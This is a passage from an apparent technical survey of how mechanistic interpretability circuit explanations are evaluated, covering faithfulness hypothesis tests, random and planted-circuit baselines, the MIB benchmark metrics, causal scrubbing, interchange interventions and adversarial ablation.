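If the two are equivalent, each should do better on about half of the prompts. The null hypothesis is that the share of prompts with Δ > 0 is between 40% and 60%. The test statistic is the distance between the observed share and one half. A circuit passes if the test fails to reject this hypothesis.

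Passing is weak evidence, because a test with too few prompts rarely rejects a circuit. If a circuit beats the model on 2 of 10 prompts, the p-value is 0.18 and the circuit passes. At the same rate over 100 prompts, the p-value is below 0.0001 and it fails. Shi and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit beats GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts. With ten prompts, the test would miss a difference of that size about 73% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss real differences.

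Reversing the null hypothesis would fix this, because a small sample would then count against the circuit. The researcher would assume that the circuit's share of wins lies outside the 40–60% range and require the data to rule that out in both directions. No result from ten prompts could do so, and with 100 prompts the circuit would have to win 49, 50 or 51 times.

The test also ignores how far the circuit's logit difference is from the model's. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt fails because it never exceeds the model's, while a circuit whose logit difference is 2.0 too high on half of the prompts and 2.0 too low on the rest passes. Researchers therefore need to report the average size of the gap as well.

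### Independence

If a circuit is solely responsible for a model's performance on a task, the score of its complement (the model with the circuit removed) should be statistically independent of the full model's score across prompts. Shi and colleagues take this independence as the null hypothesis. They measure dependence between the scores with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear relationships, then shuffle the full model's scores among the prompts many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a stronger relationship than the real pairing.

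A circuit again passes when the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, so it can pass because there is too little data. It can also pass when removing it does no harm. If the complement still solved the task with exactly the same logit difference on every prompt, its score would be constant, and a constant is independent of every other variable. The researcher therefore has to check separately that performance fell when the circuit was removed.

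### Minimality

For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues remove one edge from the circuit and measure the average absolute change in its score. To find out how much removing an unnecessary edge would change the score, they add a random path from input to output, remove one of the new edges, and take the same measurement. They repeat this second procedure 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit.

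The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit's own edge has a larger effect than removing a padding edge in more than 90% of comparisons. Rejecting it means the edge is unnecessary, and one unnecessary edge is enough for the circuit to fail the test.

Testing every edge at the 5% level would produce many false alarms. The indirect-object circuit has about 960 edges in this analysis, so up to 48 could fail by chance. Shi and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of edges tested. For the docstring circuit, with about 24 edges, the level becomes 0.05 ÷ 24 = 0.002. With 1,000 padding edges, an edge of that circuit counts as unnecessary if it beats fewer than about 870 of them. The correction is conservative, so large circuits pass more easily.

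The result also depends on which random paths are used as padding. If they do almost nothing, an edge with a tiny effect will look necessary by comparison. If one of them happens to include a component that matters, a useful edge may look unnecessary.

### Sufficiency and partial necessity

In the sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues compare the candidate circuit with random circuits, which they build by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reaches a chosen number of edges. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is more faithful than a random circuit at most 90% of the time. The test statistic is the share of random circuits that are less faithful than the candidate.

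With 100 random circuits, the candidate has to beat at least 96 to pass at the 5% level. A circuit that beats 90% of all random circuits would beat 95 or more of the 100 with probability 0.058, and 96 or more with probability 0.024.

This test errs in the opposite direction from the equivalence test, because the circuit passes only if the null hypothesis is rejected. A circuit that truly beats 95% of random circuits would reach 96 wins only about 44% of the time. With 1,000 random circuits, it would pass almost every time. The extra runs are practical for small models, since the software from Shi and colleagues evaluates hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics card.

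The partial necessity test works the same way with the ablation reversed. The null hypothesis is that ablating the candidate does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits either from the complement or from the entire model. Drawing from the complement makes the test easier, because the random circuits can't include any of the candidate's edges.

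### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested two circuits that Tracr had compiled from programs and four that researchers had found in trained models. One compiled model calculates the proportion of "x" characters and the other reverses a list. Among the trained circuits, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, comes from a two-layer model, and the docstring circuit comes from a four-layer model.

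| Circuit | Beats the model on | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" (compiled) | equal by design | pass | pass | pass |
| List reversal (compiled) | equal by design | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% of inputs | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |

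(The caption of the original results table says that a tick means a rejected null hypothesis, which would reverse these verdicts. The text treats ticks as passes.)

Some of the passes are less certain than they appear in the table. The compiled circuits match their models exactly, so Shi and colleagues could not run the equivalence test on them and counted them as passing by construction. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.67, but on only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues report in the main text that the docstring circuit passes minimality, but in an appendix they report that it fails and that fewer than half of its edges are significant. Either way, they could remove a few of its edges without affecting faithfulness.

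Shi and colleagues removed edges from circuits in GPT-2 small one at a time, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about 50% of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit without losing faithfulness, so neither circuit was minimal. The trimmed circuits would still need to be tested on new prompts.

All four trained circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the whole model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges. Ablating each of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random parts of the model outside it. The docstring circuit failed the same test against random parts of the whole model.

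The 90% and 30% figures don't mean that the GPT-2 circuits are better, because the circuits differ greatly in size. The induction circuit has only about six edges, so a random circuit that included each edge of the model with 90% probability would contain all six about 53% of the time (0.9^6), and should then be about as faithful. It would almost never contain all 960 edges of the indirect-object circuit. Shi and colleagues therefore also calculated how often the random circuits contained the candidate circuit. For induction, random circuits matched the candidate's faithfulness roughly as often as they contained it, as one would expect if the circuit were correct. The docstring circuit fitted this pattern less well.

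One result counts against relying on necessity alone. For the two GPT-2 circuits, resample-ablating the entire model did less damage than resample-ablating only the circuit, which did not happen with zero ablation. A possible reason is that a fully resampled model gives its normal answer to the corrupted prompt, while a partly resampled one mixes activations from two prompts and can end up further from the original answer.

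### Making the random comparison harder

The random circuits determine how much a pass is worth. Most random circuits break the model completely, so a candidate can beat all of them and still be a poor explanation. CircuitKIT, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, adds a second comparison with the components that have the largest weights. It also reports

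z = (circuit's score − average score of random circuits) ÷ standard deviation of the random scores

A circuit can have a large z-score even if it explains little of the behaviour. If random circuits recover 1% of the behaviour on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a circuit that recovers only 21% has a z-score of 20. The z-score shows only that the circuit was not selected at random.

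*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (July 2026), a good example of current practice, used EAP-IG to find animacy circuits in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. "The bridge was inspected by the" is likely to be followed by a person, such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something inanimate, such as "storm". The study used 500 pairs of prompts per model to find the circuits and tested them on the remaining pairs that the model got right. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its edges to reach 85% faithfulness, and the other models needed 7–13%.

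At those sizes, the circuits were 86 to 94 percentage points more faithful than random sets of edges, so the random edges recovered close to nothing. This shows that not just any circuit of that size would do, but random circuits are easy to beat. The connection from the input to the first MLP was among the most important in these models, and a random circuit with 10% of the edges lacks any particular edge 90% of the time. Most random circuits may therefore have failed because they lacked one or two connections that the model needs for nearly everything.

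The study's ablations suggest a stricter baseline, in which every random circuit includes the 20 highest-ranked edges and only the rest are drawn at random. Removing just those 20 edges from each of the four full models cut faithfulness below 0.1, while removing other sets of 20 reduced it far less. If random circuits that include those 20 edges also reached 85%, there would be little evidence for the remaining edges of the published circuits.

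The study also repeated the search with three different discovery sets. The resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0, measured as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two random circuits that each contain 10% of a model's edges would have an overlap of about 0.05. The choice of edges therefore depends little on which 500 pairs the researchers draw. But all three searches used the same sentence template, metric and method, so the circuits would probably share any errors these cause.

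Changing the task had a larger effect. When the study replaced the common nouns in the answers with names and searched again, the new circuits had an overlap of only about 0.4 to 0.7 with the old ones. When it changed both the prompts and the answers, the original circuits mostly failed:

| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 86% | 5% |
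| Gemma 3 4B | 84% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 94% | 52% |

The study concludes that the circuit it found is specific to this kind of animacy judgement. Neither the random edges nor the repeated searches would have revealed that limit.

### Models with a planted circuit

Random circuits provide a lower bound. For an upper bound, researchers need a model whose correct circuit they already know, so they can count the edges a method finds and misses. Tracr provides such models, although their weights look quite unlike those of ordinarily trained models.

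InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, was built to close that gap. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes the method, which starts from a Tracr model and trains a new transformer to match it. Training swaps activations between inputs and rewards the new model when each part of the circuit responds as its Tracr counterpart would. It also penalises any effect from components outside the circuit. The resulting weights and activations are closer to those of naturally trained models.

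This procedure often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 new tasks to InterpBench. For 21 of them, the trained model did not reproduce the program's behaviour on held-out inputs, and one program did not compile in time, which left eight. The check was needed because a planted circuit is known only if the model performs the task. But the remaining tasks are those that suit this kind of training, and they may also be the easiest to analyse.

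Planted models could also show how often a test misses an error, a question Shi and colleagues left open. A researcher could delete one edge from the correct circuit, or add a useless one, and count how often each test rejects the altered circuit. A test that accepts most of the altered circuits is of little use, even if it also accepts the correct one.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

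*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public benchmark for methods that find circuits. The benchmark covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It uses the baseline-subtracted form of faithfulness, in which a circuit scores 0 if it matches the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model.

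A researcher could choose the circuit size that makes a method look best, so Mueller and colleagues score each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plot faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and zero is best.

A random ordering of edges gives a baseline for CPR and CMD. Its circuits recover almost nothing until they contain half of the network, and everything when they contain all of it. If recovery rises in a straight line between those points, the area under the curve is 0.25, so the CPR is about 0.25 and the CMD about 0.75. Mueller and colleagues measured CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75 for random orderings.

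The benchmark separates discovery from testing more carefully than most individual studies do. It provides training data for finding circuits, validation data for choosing settings, a public test set, and a private test set that researchers can use only by submitting their circuits. For indirect object identification, the private test set has names and objects that are not in the training data or the public test set. Repeated submissions could still leak some information about the private test set.

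Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a planted indirect-object circuit. They used it to score circuit-finding methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random edge of the true circuit above a random edge outside it. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Method | CMD for indirect objects in GPT-2 small | AUROC on the planted circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 0.75 | 0.44 |
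| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| EAP with resample ablation | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over internal activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Patching each edge exactly gave the best CMD in GPT-2 small, but in the planted model it ranked edges worse than every other method, including random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, or that measuring edges one at a time doesn't predict what happens when many are missing. EAP with mean ablation did well on the planted circuit but poorly in GPT-2 small.

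### Recent scores and how to read them

In late 2025, three teams entered eight methods in a competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries reached a CMD of 0.02 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.03 for existing methods. This task therefore hardly separates good methods any more. One of those entries came from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They recalculated each edge's score on many resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose score changed sign. This often helped, but their CMD on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain EAP. That task has only 110 training examples and 50 private test questions.

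CPR scores have continued to rise. In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported in *Matryoshka attribution* that their method, MAttr, led the public leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. MAttr learns to rank the components. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, partly ablates the components ranked below that cutoff, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer.

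A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favour the correct answer more than five times as strongly as the full model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR rewards such overshooting and gives little weight to small circuits. Circuits with up to 2% of the edges, the ones most researchers would want to interpret, account for less than 2% of the area.

A method's CPR and CMD may describe different circuits. In the competition's results, one version of EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on indirect objects in Gemma 2 2B. A curve that averages 3.20 is at least 2.2 away from 1 on average, so the CMD of 0.04 must come from a different selection of edges. A reader who saw both figures would wrongly conclude that a single set of circuits was both strong and close to the model.

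*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared MAttr's published circuits with those of JuntaLearner, the paper's own method, which trains on groups of components and measures the effect of removing them. Over the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task, the sum of 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, so their average CMDs were about 0.24 and 0.92. MAttr, the leader on CPR, did worse on CMD than the random orderings that Mueller and colleagues tested, although this comparison is rough because the circuits consist of different kinds of component. A few cases of extreme overshooting could also account for much of MAttr's average.

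Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a third summary, which gives more weight to small circuits and no credit for scores above 1. On subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one method found circuits that worked even at the smallest sizes, while another's recovered nothing until they contained about 1% of the components and then scored above 1. The second method did slightly better on both CPR and CMD, but the first did better on the new summary, by 0.76 to 0.59. A researcher who chose the summary after seeing these curves could make either method look better.

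They also compare the damage a circuit's removal does to its own task with the damage it does to other tasks:

net = damage to the task − average damage to the other tasks

A circuit's net score is the damage that removing it does to its own task, minus the average damage to the other tasks. Each is measured as a share of the damage from ablating every candidate component, with damage to the circuit's own task capped at 1 and improvements on other tasks counted as zero. If removing a circuit destroys 80% of its own task's ability and an average of 90% of the others, its net score is −0.1. One version of EAP-IG matched the best methods at disabling four of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, but its net score was negative on three. It tended to rank the same heads highest for every task. Comparing these circuits with random ones would not have exposed the problem, because removing generally important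 heads also does more damage than removing random heads.

The new measures call for some caution because the same work introduces both them and JuntaLearner, a method that does well on them. JuntaLearner's best average net score, 0.54, comes from choosing the highest-scoring settings for each model and task. With one setting per model, it scored 0.48, while the simpler method of patching each head and ranking heads by the result scored 0.47. JuntaLearner's advantage on CMD is better evidence, because other researchers had already defined that measure and JuntaLearner ran on the benchmark with a single untuned setting.

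### Whether success on planted circuits carries over

A method that can't find a planted circuit has failed under favourable conditions, provided it had enough data and the researcher scored it against the version of the circuit that its ablation defines. Success is weaker evidence that the method works on models trained without a planted circuit. InterpBench's training penalises effects from outside the circuit, so it discourages the backup heads and scattered contributions that made the indirect-object circuit hard to identify. A method that can't detect redundancy could still get a perfect score on a model that has none.

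The results from Shi and colleagues fit this concern. The compiled circuits passed every idealized test, while the two circuits from GPT-2 small passed none. That could mean that the published GPT-2 circuits are wrong, or that trained models don't divide into parts as cleanly as compiled ones. The tests can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows the correct circuit for GPT-2 small.

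The benchmark's scores also disagree with each other, as the results for exact patching and for EAP with mean ablation show. One planted circuit is not enough to tell how well such scores predict performance on trained models in general. Researchers would learn more from a range of planted models, including some with a deliberate backup route and some with two components that cancel each other out. If a method found circuits reliably in the simple models but missed the backups, its users would know which errors to look for in a trained model.

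## Testing what the explanation says each part does

Most circuit explanations include an account of what each component does, but ablation scores hardly test it. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads recover 87% of the logit difference under mean ablation, and they would do so even if the team had swapped the labels "Name Mover" and "Duplicate Token", because the score depends only on which components the researcher keeps. A wrong account can cause problems later, as with the pruned nodes that had one role in the full model and another in the circuit. To check the account, a researcher has to derive predictions from it and test them by intervening on the network.

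### Swaps that should change nothing

If a component carries only one piece of information, its activation on one input should work as well as its activation on any other input that shares that information. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses this idea to test a whole explanation at once. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of steps and assigns a component to each step. Causal scrubbing then swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

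Suppose a small network takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C is irrelevant.

| Input | A: first above 3? | B: second above 3? | D: either? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6, 7) | yes | yes | yes |
| (8, 0, 4) | yes | no | yes |
| (1, 9, 2) | no | yes | yes |
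| (2, 0, 9) | no | no | no |

While the network processes (5, 6, 7), A can take its activation from (8, 0, 4) but not from (1, 9, 2), and B can take its activation from (1, 9, 2) but not from (8, 0, 4). D can use either input, and C can use any of the four. If the answer changes when A takes its activation from (8, 0, 4), then A carries more than a yes or no, perhaps the size of the number, and later components use that extra information.

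The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input at random.
2. For each component that feeds the output and has a step in the explanation, pick another input at random on which that step has the same value.
3. For everything else that feeds the output, take the activations from one unrelated random input.
4. Treat each input from step 2 as the new reference for its component, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds that component, until you reach the network's input.
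5. Run the network forwards with all these activations in place, and average its performance over many reference inputs.

All the swaps happen together, so one run can mix activations from dozens of inputs. If the explanation is right, average performance should stay the same.

### What the scores have shown

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets balances. According to the explanation, two heads check whether the string opens correctly and has equal numbers of each bracket, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. Scores were on a scale from 0%, the model's loss with the answers shuffled, to 100%, the intact model's loss. The explanation scored 88% with an added account of where the first two heads get their information, 84% with an account of the third head's inputs instead, and 72% with both.

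More detailed explanations tend to score lower because they permit more swaps. An explanation that treats no two inputs as equivalent and no component as irrelevant permits no swaps, so it scores 100% even though it explains nothing. Scores are therefore comparable only between explanations that are about equally specific.

The team's second example shows how this can go wrong. A simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model recovered only 35% of performance. The researchers then let information flow along more paths, such as by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and the score rose to 86%. The changes may well be right, but they loosened the explanation, and the team made them while watching the score. Until someone repeats the test on new text, the 86% shows only how well the explanation fits the data used to adjust it. Redwood Research recommended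 using causal scrubbing "in the inner loop" of research. This is a good way to find an explanation, but the result then needs separate confirmation.

A researcher who helped find the indirect-object circuit later applied causal scrubbing to it. The first version let MLPs pass on information freely but scrubbed all heads except those in the circuit, which were connected through the queries, keys, values and positions in the published diagram. This recovered 50% of the logit difference on average, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. A stricter version, in which the circuit's heads could affect one another only directly, recovered 22% on average, with a standard deviation of 64 percentage points.

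If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 19% of runs in the first version and 37% in the second would have favoured the wrong name. The intact model does so on less than 1% of prompts. The drop between the versions suggests that the heads pass much of their information to one another through MLPs, which the three-step explanation leaves out. Some of the fall from the original 87% may come from resampling, which adds noise that averaging over prompts removes. The 50% figure therefore can't be read as the share of the explanation that is true.

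Gao and colleagues' circuits for Python code also fall short of the standard. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* splits it into two conditions. Values of a node that are equivalent under the explanation must be interchangeable, and the value of any node that is irrelevant under the explanation must be replaceable with any value from ordinary text. To test the first condition, the team restricted every node to two values. The circuits still worked for some tasks but failed for many others, and the team concludes that its method "does not perform well" here. The second condition was much harder to meet than a mean-ablation test.

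Some of these failures are only weak evidence against the circuits. In the bracket-counting circuit, one node takes three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Forcing it to take only two values would make even a correct explanation fail the test, so that failure is evidence only against the claim that the node is binary.

It is still unclear how high a score should be. Some months after causal scrubbing was published, one of its authors said they had made a substantial mistake in thinking they knew what the percentages meant. This author would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%, but could not tell from the actual scores whether the explanations were good enough or "so wrong as to be basically useless". The author later said these results had convinced the team to give up interpretability research.

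### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing swaps activations that are interchangeable under the explanation and checks that the model's behaviour stays the same. An interchange intervention swaps in an activation that should change the answer under the explanation, and checks that the answer changes as predicted.

Suppose the explanation of indirect object identification has two steps: record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then output the other person. For "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the recorded value is "second" and the answer is "Juana". In a similar prompt, Mary and John find the mango and Mary gives it away, so the value is "first" and the answer is "John". The test runs the first prompt but replaces the activation that supposedly records the giver's position with the one from the second prompt. If the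 explanation is correct, the network should now answer "Kristi", which is not the right answer to either prompt. A replacement that merely damaged the network would be unlikely to produce that answer consistently, though a network guessing between the two names would give it half the time.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Wang and colleagues ran an informal test of the same kind, using prompts with reversed position and name signals.

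Causal abstraction is the theory behind these tests. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability and warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. The theory needs a map that translates the network's activations into the values of the proposed algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

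A single neuron rarely holds a whole variable, so researchers have to search for where the variable is represented. Distributed alignment search, a common method, uses gradient descent to rotate the space of activations until a few of the new coordinates seem to hold the variable, meaning that swapping their values has the effect the algorithm predicts. The researcher still has to propose the algorithm and choose where in the network to look. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong alignments can miss a structure that is there.

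### When the map can be anything

The opposite error is more worrying, because a learned map can also find a structure that is not there. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

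- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof covers swaps between values that real inputs can produce, which are the swaps researchers make in practice.

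The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. Since no two inputs share an activation, the activation identifies the input, and a sufficiently complicated map can work as a lookup table that assigns each activation whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map has to convert the altered values back into an activation. It can produce one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires, because the third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, and the network could be computing something else entirely.

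The conditions are plausible but not certain. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding error, transformers with randomly chosen weights almost surely meet the second condition. The third can fail in theory because a language model's last layer may be too narrow for some tokens ever to be the top choice, though this seems rare in practice.

The experiments went further than the theorem by fitting the algorithm to networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested the two-step algorithm above on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. A linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the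 task.

Another experiment undermined a claim about where a network holds its intermediate results. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, these results were much easier to find with linear maps in the earlier layers than in the third. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared. The score for one algorithm, which only carries the first input forward, stayed near 50% with every map. The team's further tests suggest that their map was too small to fit this algorithm, so even when theory guarantees that a perfect map exists, training may not find it.

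Sutter and colleagues partly agree with the objection that the theorem describes extreme overfitting, which held-out data should expose. The learned maps for indirect objects failed when the training and test prompts used different names. But when the names overlapped, the maps generalised to new prompts, even in untrained models. A meaningless explanation would therefore have passed a test on a random split of the prompts, as would the pronoun circuits that failed on same-gender prompts.

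Another reply is to allow only linear maps. The proof then no longer applies, but there is growing evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, so the restriction can rule out a true explanation. Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy, and advise deciding case by case. They lean towards the linear maps in their own results but admit they can't justify this formally.

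Training the same map in the same way on an untrained copy of the network would at least show how well the map can score without anything the network learned. If it scores 100% on both copies, we can't infer anything from the result about what the network learned. If it scores 95% on the trained copy and 55% on the untrained one, the map is using something the network learned in training. The linear results in Pythia look more like the second case.

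Many circuit explanations are less exposed to the problem because they give particular heads specific roles, and researchers test them by swapping whole activations without learning a map. The problem becomes serious when a researcher searches for the directions in which a head stores information and counts successful swaps as evidence.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both judge an explanation by the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, add direct checks on the intermediate steps. They divide the network into successive parts and the explanation into the same number of steps. One function, α, translates activations into the explanation's terms, and another, γ, translates back. The explanation is valid with error rate ε if four axioms each hold on at least a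 share 1 − ε of inputs, for every part i:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's translated state after part i matches the explanation run from the start through step i. |
| Component equivalence | It also matches step i applied to the network's own translated state just before part i. |
| Prefix replaceability | The network gives the same answer when steps 1 to i replace its first i parts. |
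| Component replaceability | It gives the same answer when step i alone replaces part i. |

Written out, the first axiom is

Pr[α(network through part i, on x) = explanation through step i, on α(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

An explanation's steps need to be tested in sequence as well as individually, because errors build up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs and the errors are independent, at least one step will be wrong on about 40% of inputs (1 − 0.95^10). Palumbo and colleagues note that an influential earlier explanation of a network that performs modular addition came with evidence for individual steps but not for the steps in sequence.

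They tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer trained on a logic problem. The network reads ten conditions of the form "x or y" on up to five true-or-false variables and decides whether any assignment of the variables meets all ten. According to the explanation, the first layer reads the conditions. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and the network answers yes if any of them is active. The team described the neurons in two ways. The simple description lists the assignments that activate each neuron, while the detailed one uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active.

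| Error rate | Simple description | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons are active | 31% | 18% |
| The network's answer, with the explanation replacing everything up to the neurons | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple description is better if judged only by the final answer. But it is much worse at predicting which neurons are active, so it is the less accurate account of how the network reaches that answer. Testing the axioms about internal states was the only way to detect this.

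The axioms also have adjustable parts, mainly in the translations. The error rates of 0.3% and 1.3% depend on setting each active neuron to 2, well above the 0.5 that counted as active. Without this amplification, they were about 13% and 25%. The first-layer explanation matched the network on every test formula when "x or y" and "y or x" counted as the same condition, but its error rate was 85% when the order had to match. Ignoring the order is reasonable because the second layer hardly responds to it.

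In the modular addition network, the result depended on how Palumbo and colleagues rounded continuous values. The match was perfect when they treated two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything downstream, but the error rate was 100% when they instead rounded the second component's values to one decimal place. They warn that the more lenient rule weakens the first two axioms as checks on internal behaviour.

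The four axioms don't limit how complicated the translations can be, so the lookup-table trick would probably satisfy them as well. The team describes the axioms as necessary but says they may not always be sufficient. So far, the evidence comes from two very small networks that each do a single exact task.

### Ablating part of the complement

An explanation also implies that the components it leaves out don't matter, so the behaviour should persist when a researcher ablates any subset of them. Ablating all of them at once tests only one subset, and a search that optimised the circuit's score may have selected a circuit for which the errors from that ablation cancel out.

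Take the earlier example, in which a circuit keeps a component worth +4 and leaves out two others worth +3 and −3. Suppose the researcher ablates each of those two with a probability of one half:

| Left switched on | Logit difference | Gap from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| both | 4 | 0 |
| only +3 | 7 | 3 |
| only −3 | 1 | 3 |
| neither | 4 | 0 |

The problem appears in half of the draws. The average logit difference over the four cases is still 4, so the researcher has to measure the gap on each draw before averaging. The average gap is then 1.5.

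Random ablation works on larger sets too. In the earlier case of ten components worth +1 and ten worth −1, the chance that ten random draws all fail to reveal the problem is about 3 in 100 million. But the typical change in the logit difference is only around 2. An adversarial search, which looks for the most damaging selection, would ablate all ten helpful components and lower the logit difference from 4 to −6.

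Varying the ablation also makes it harder for a small circuit to benefit from layer normalisation amplifying its output. Each partial ablation shrinks the residual stream by a different amount, so the amplification varies too, and a circuit that depends on one particular amplification will fail on many of the sampled ablations.

These schemes come from parameter decomposition, which *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes as splitting a network's weights into a sum of simple components. The method tries to trace each output to only a few of them. In the first work on the method, in early 2025, Braun and colleagues discussed the danger of inferring causes from simple ablations. The researchers then began training their decompositions with randomly chosen ablations, as in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), and later with adversarial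 ones. They report seeing the cancellation problem themselves when they prune graphs of language-model computations.

An adversary with no restrictions would reject every circuit, including correct ones. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant components each add 0.05 or −0.05 to the logit difference, at random from prompt to prompt. Together they usually change it by less than 2. But an adversary that can choose different components for each prompt will ablate the roughly 500 that raise the logit difference on that prompt, lowering it by about 25.

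The parameter decomposition researchers therefore make the adversary choose one selection for a whole batch of prompts. In the example, a component that helps on one prompt is equally likely to hurt on another, so its average effect over 100 prompts is only about 0.005. The best selection lowers the average logit difference by about 2 with a batch of 100 prompts, and by about 0.2 with a batch of 10,000. Components that push consistently in one direction, like the +3 and −3, don't average out, so the adversary can still exploit them. To separate leftover noise from a real omission, a researcher can score the adversary's selection on a second batch, where a gain that came from noise should vanish.

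### Searching for the worst prompts

The adversary can also choose the prompts. Even on the original task, a good average score can hide prompts on which the circuit and the model behave quite differently. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such prompts in the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring tasks. They used resample ablation and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model. This divergence is zero only when the two assign the same probability to every token, so it detects differences that the logit difference between two names would miss. The indirect-object and docstring circuits failed to match the model on some ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

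These prompts contained no tricks, so a user of the circuit could encounter them at any time. They may also hint at what is missing. Wang and colleagues suspected that the object in the sentence matters, since "a dog" becomes a plausible ending after "decided to give a bone to". If the worst prompts share a feature like this, the researcher has a specific hypothesis to test.

The worst case almost always gets worse as researchers search more prompts, so they should report how many they searched and give a figure such as the worst 1% as well as the maximum. With resample ablation, a prompt may also score badly only because of the replacement it happened to receive. Scoring the worst prompts again with fresh replacements would show which failures persist.

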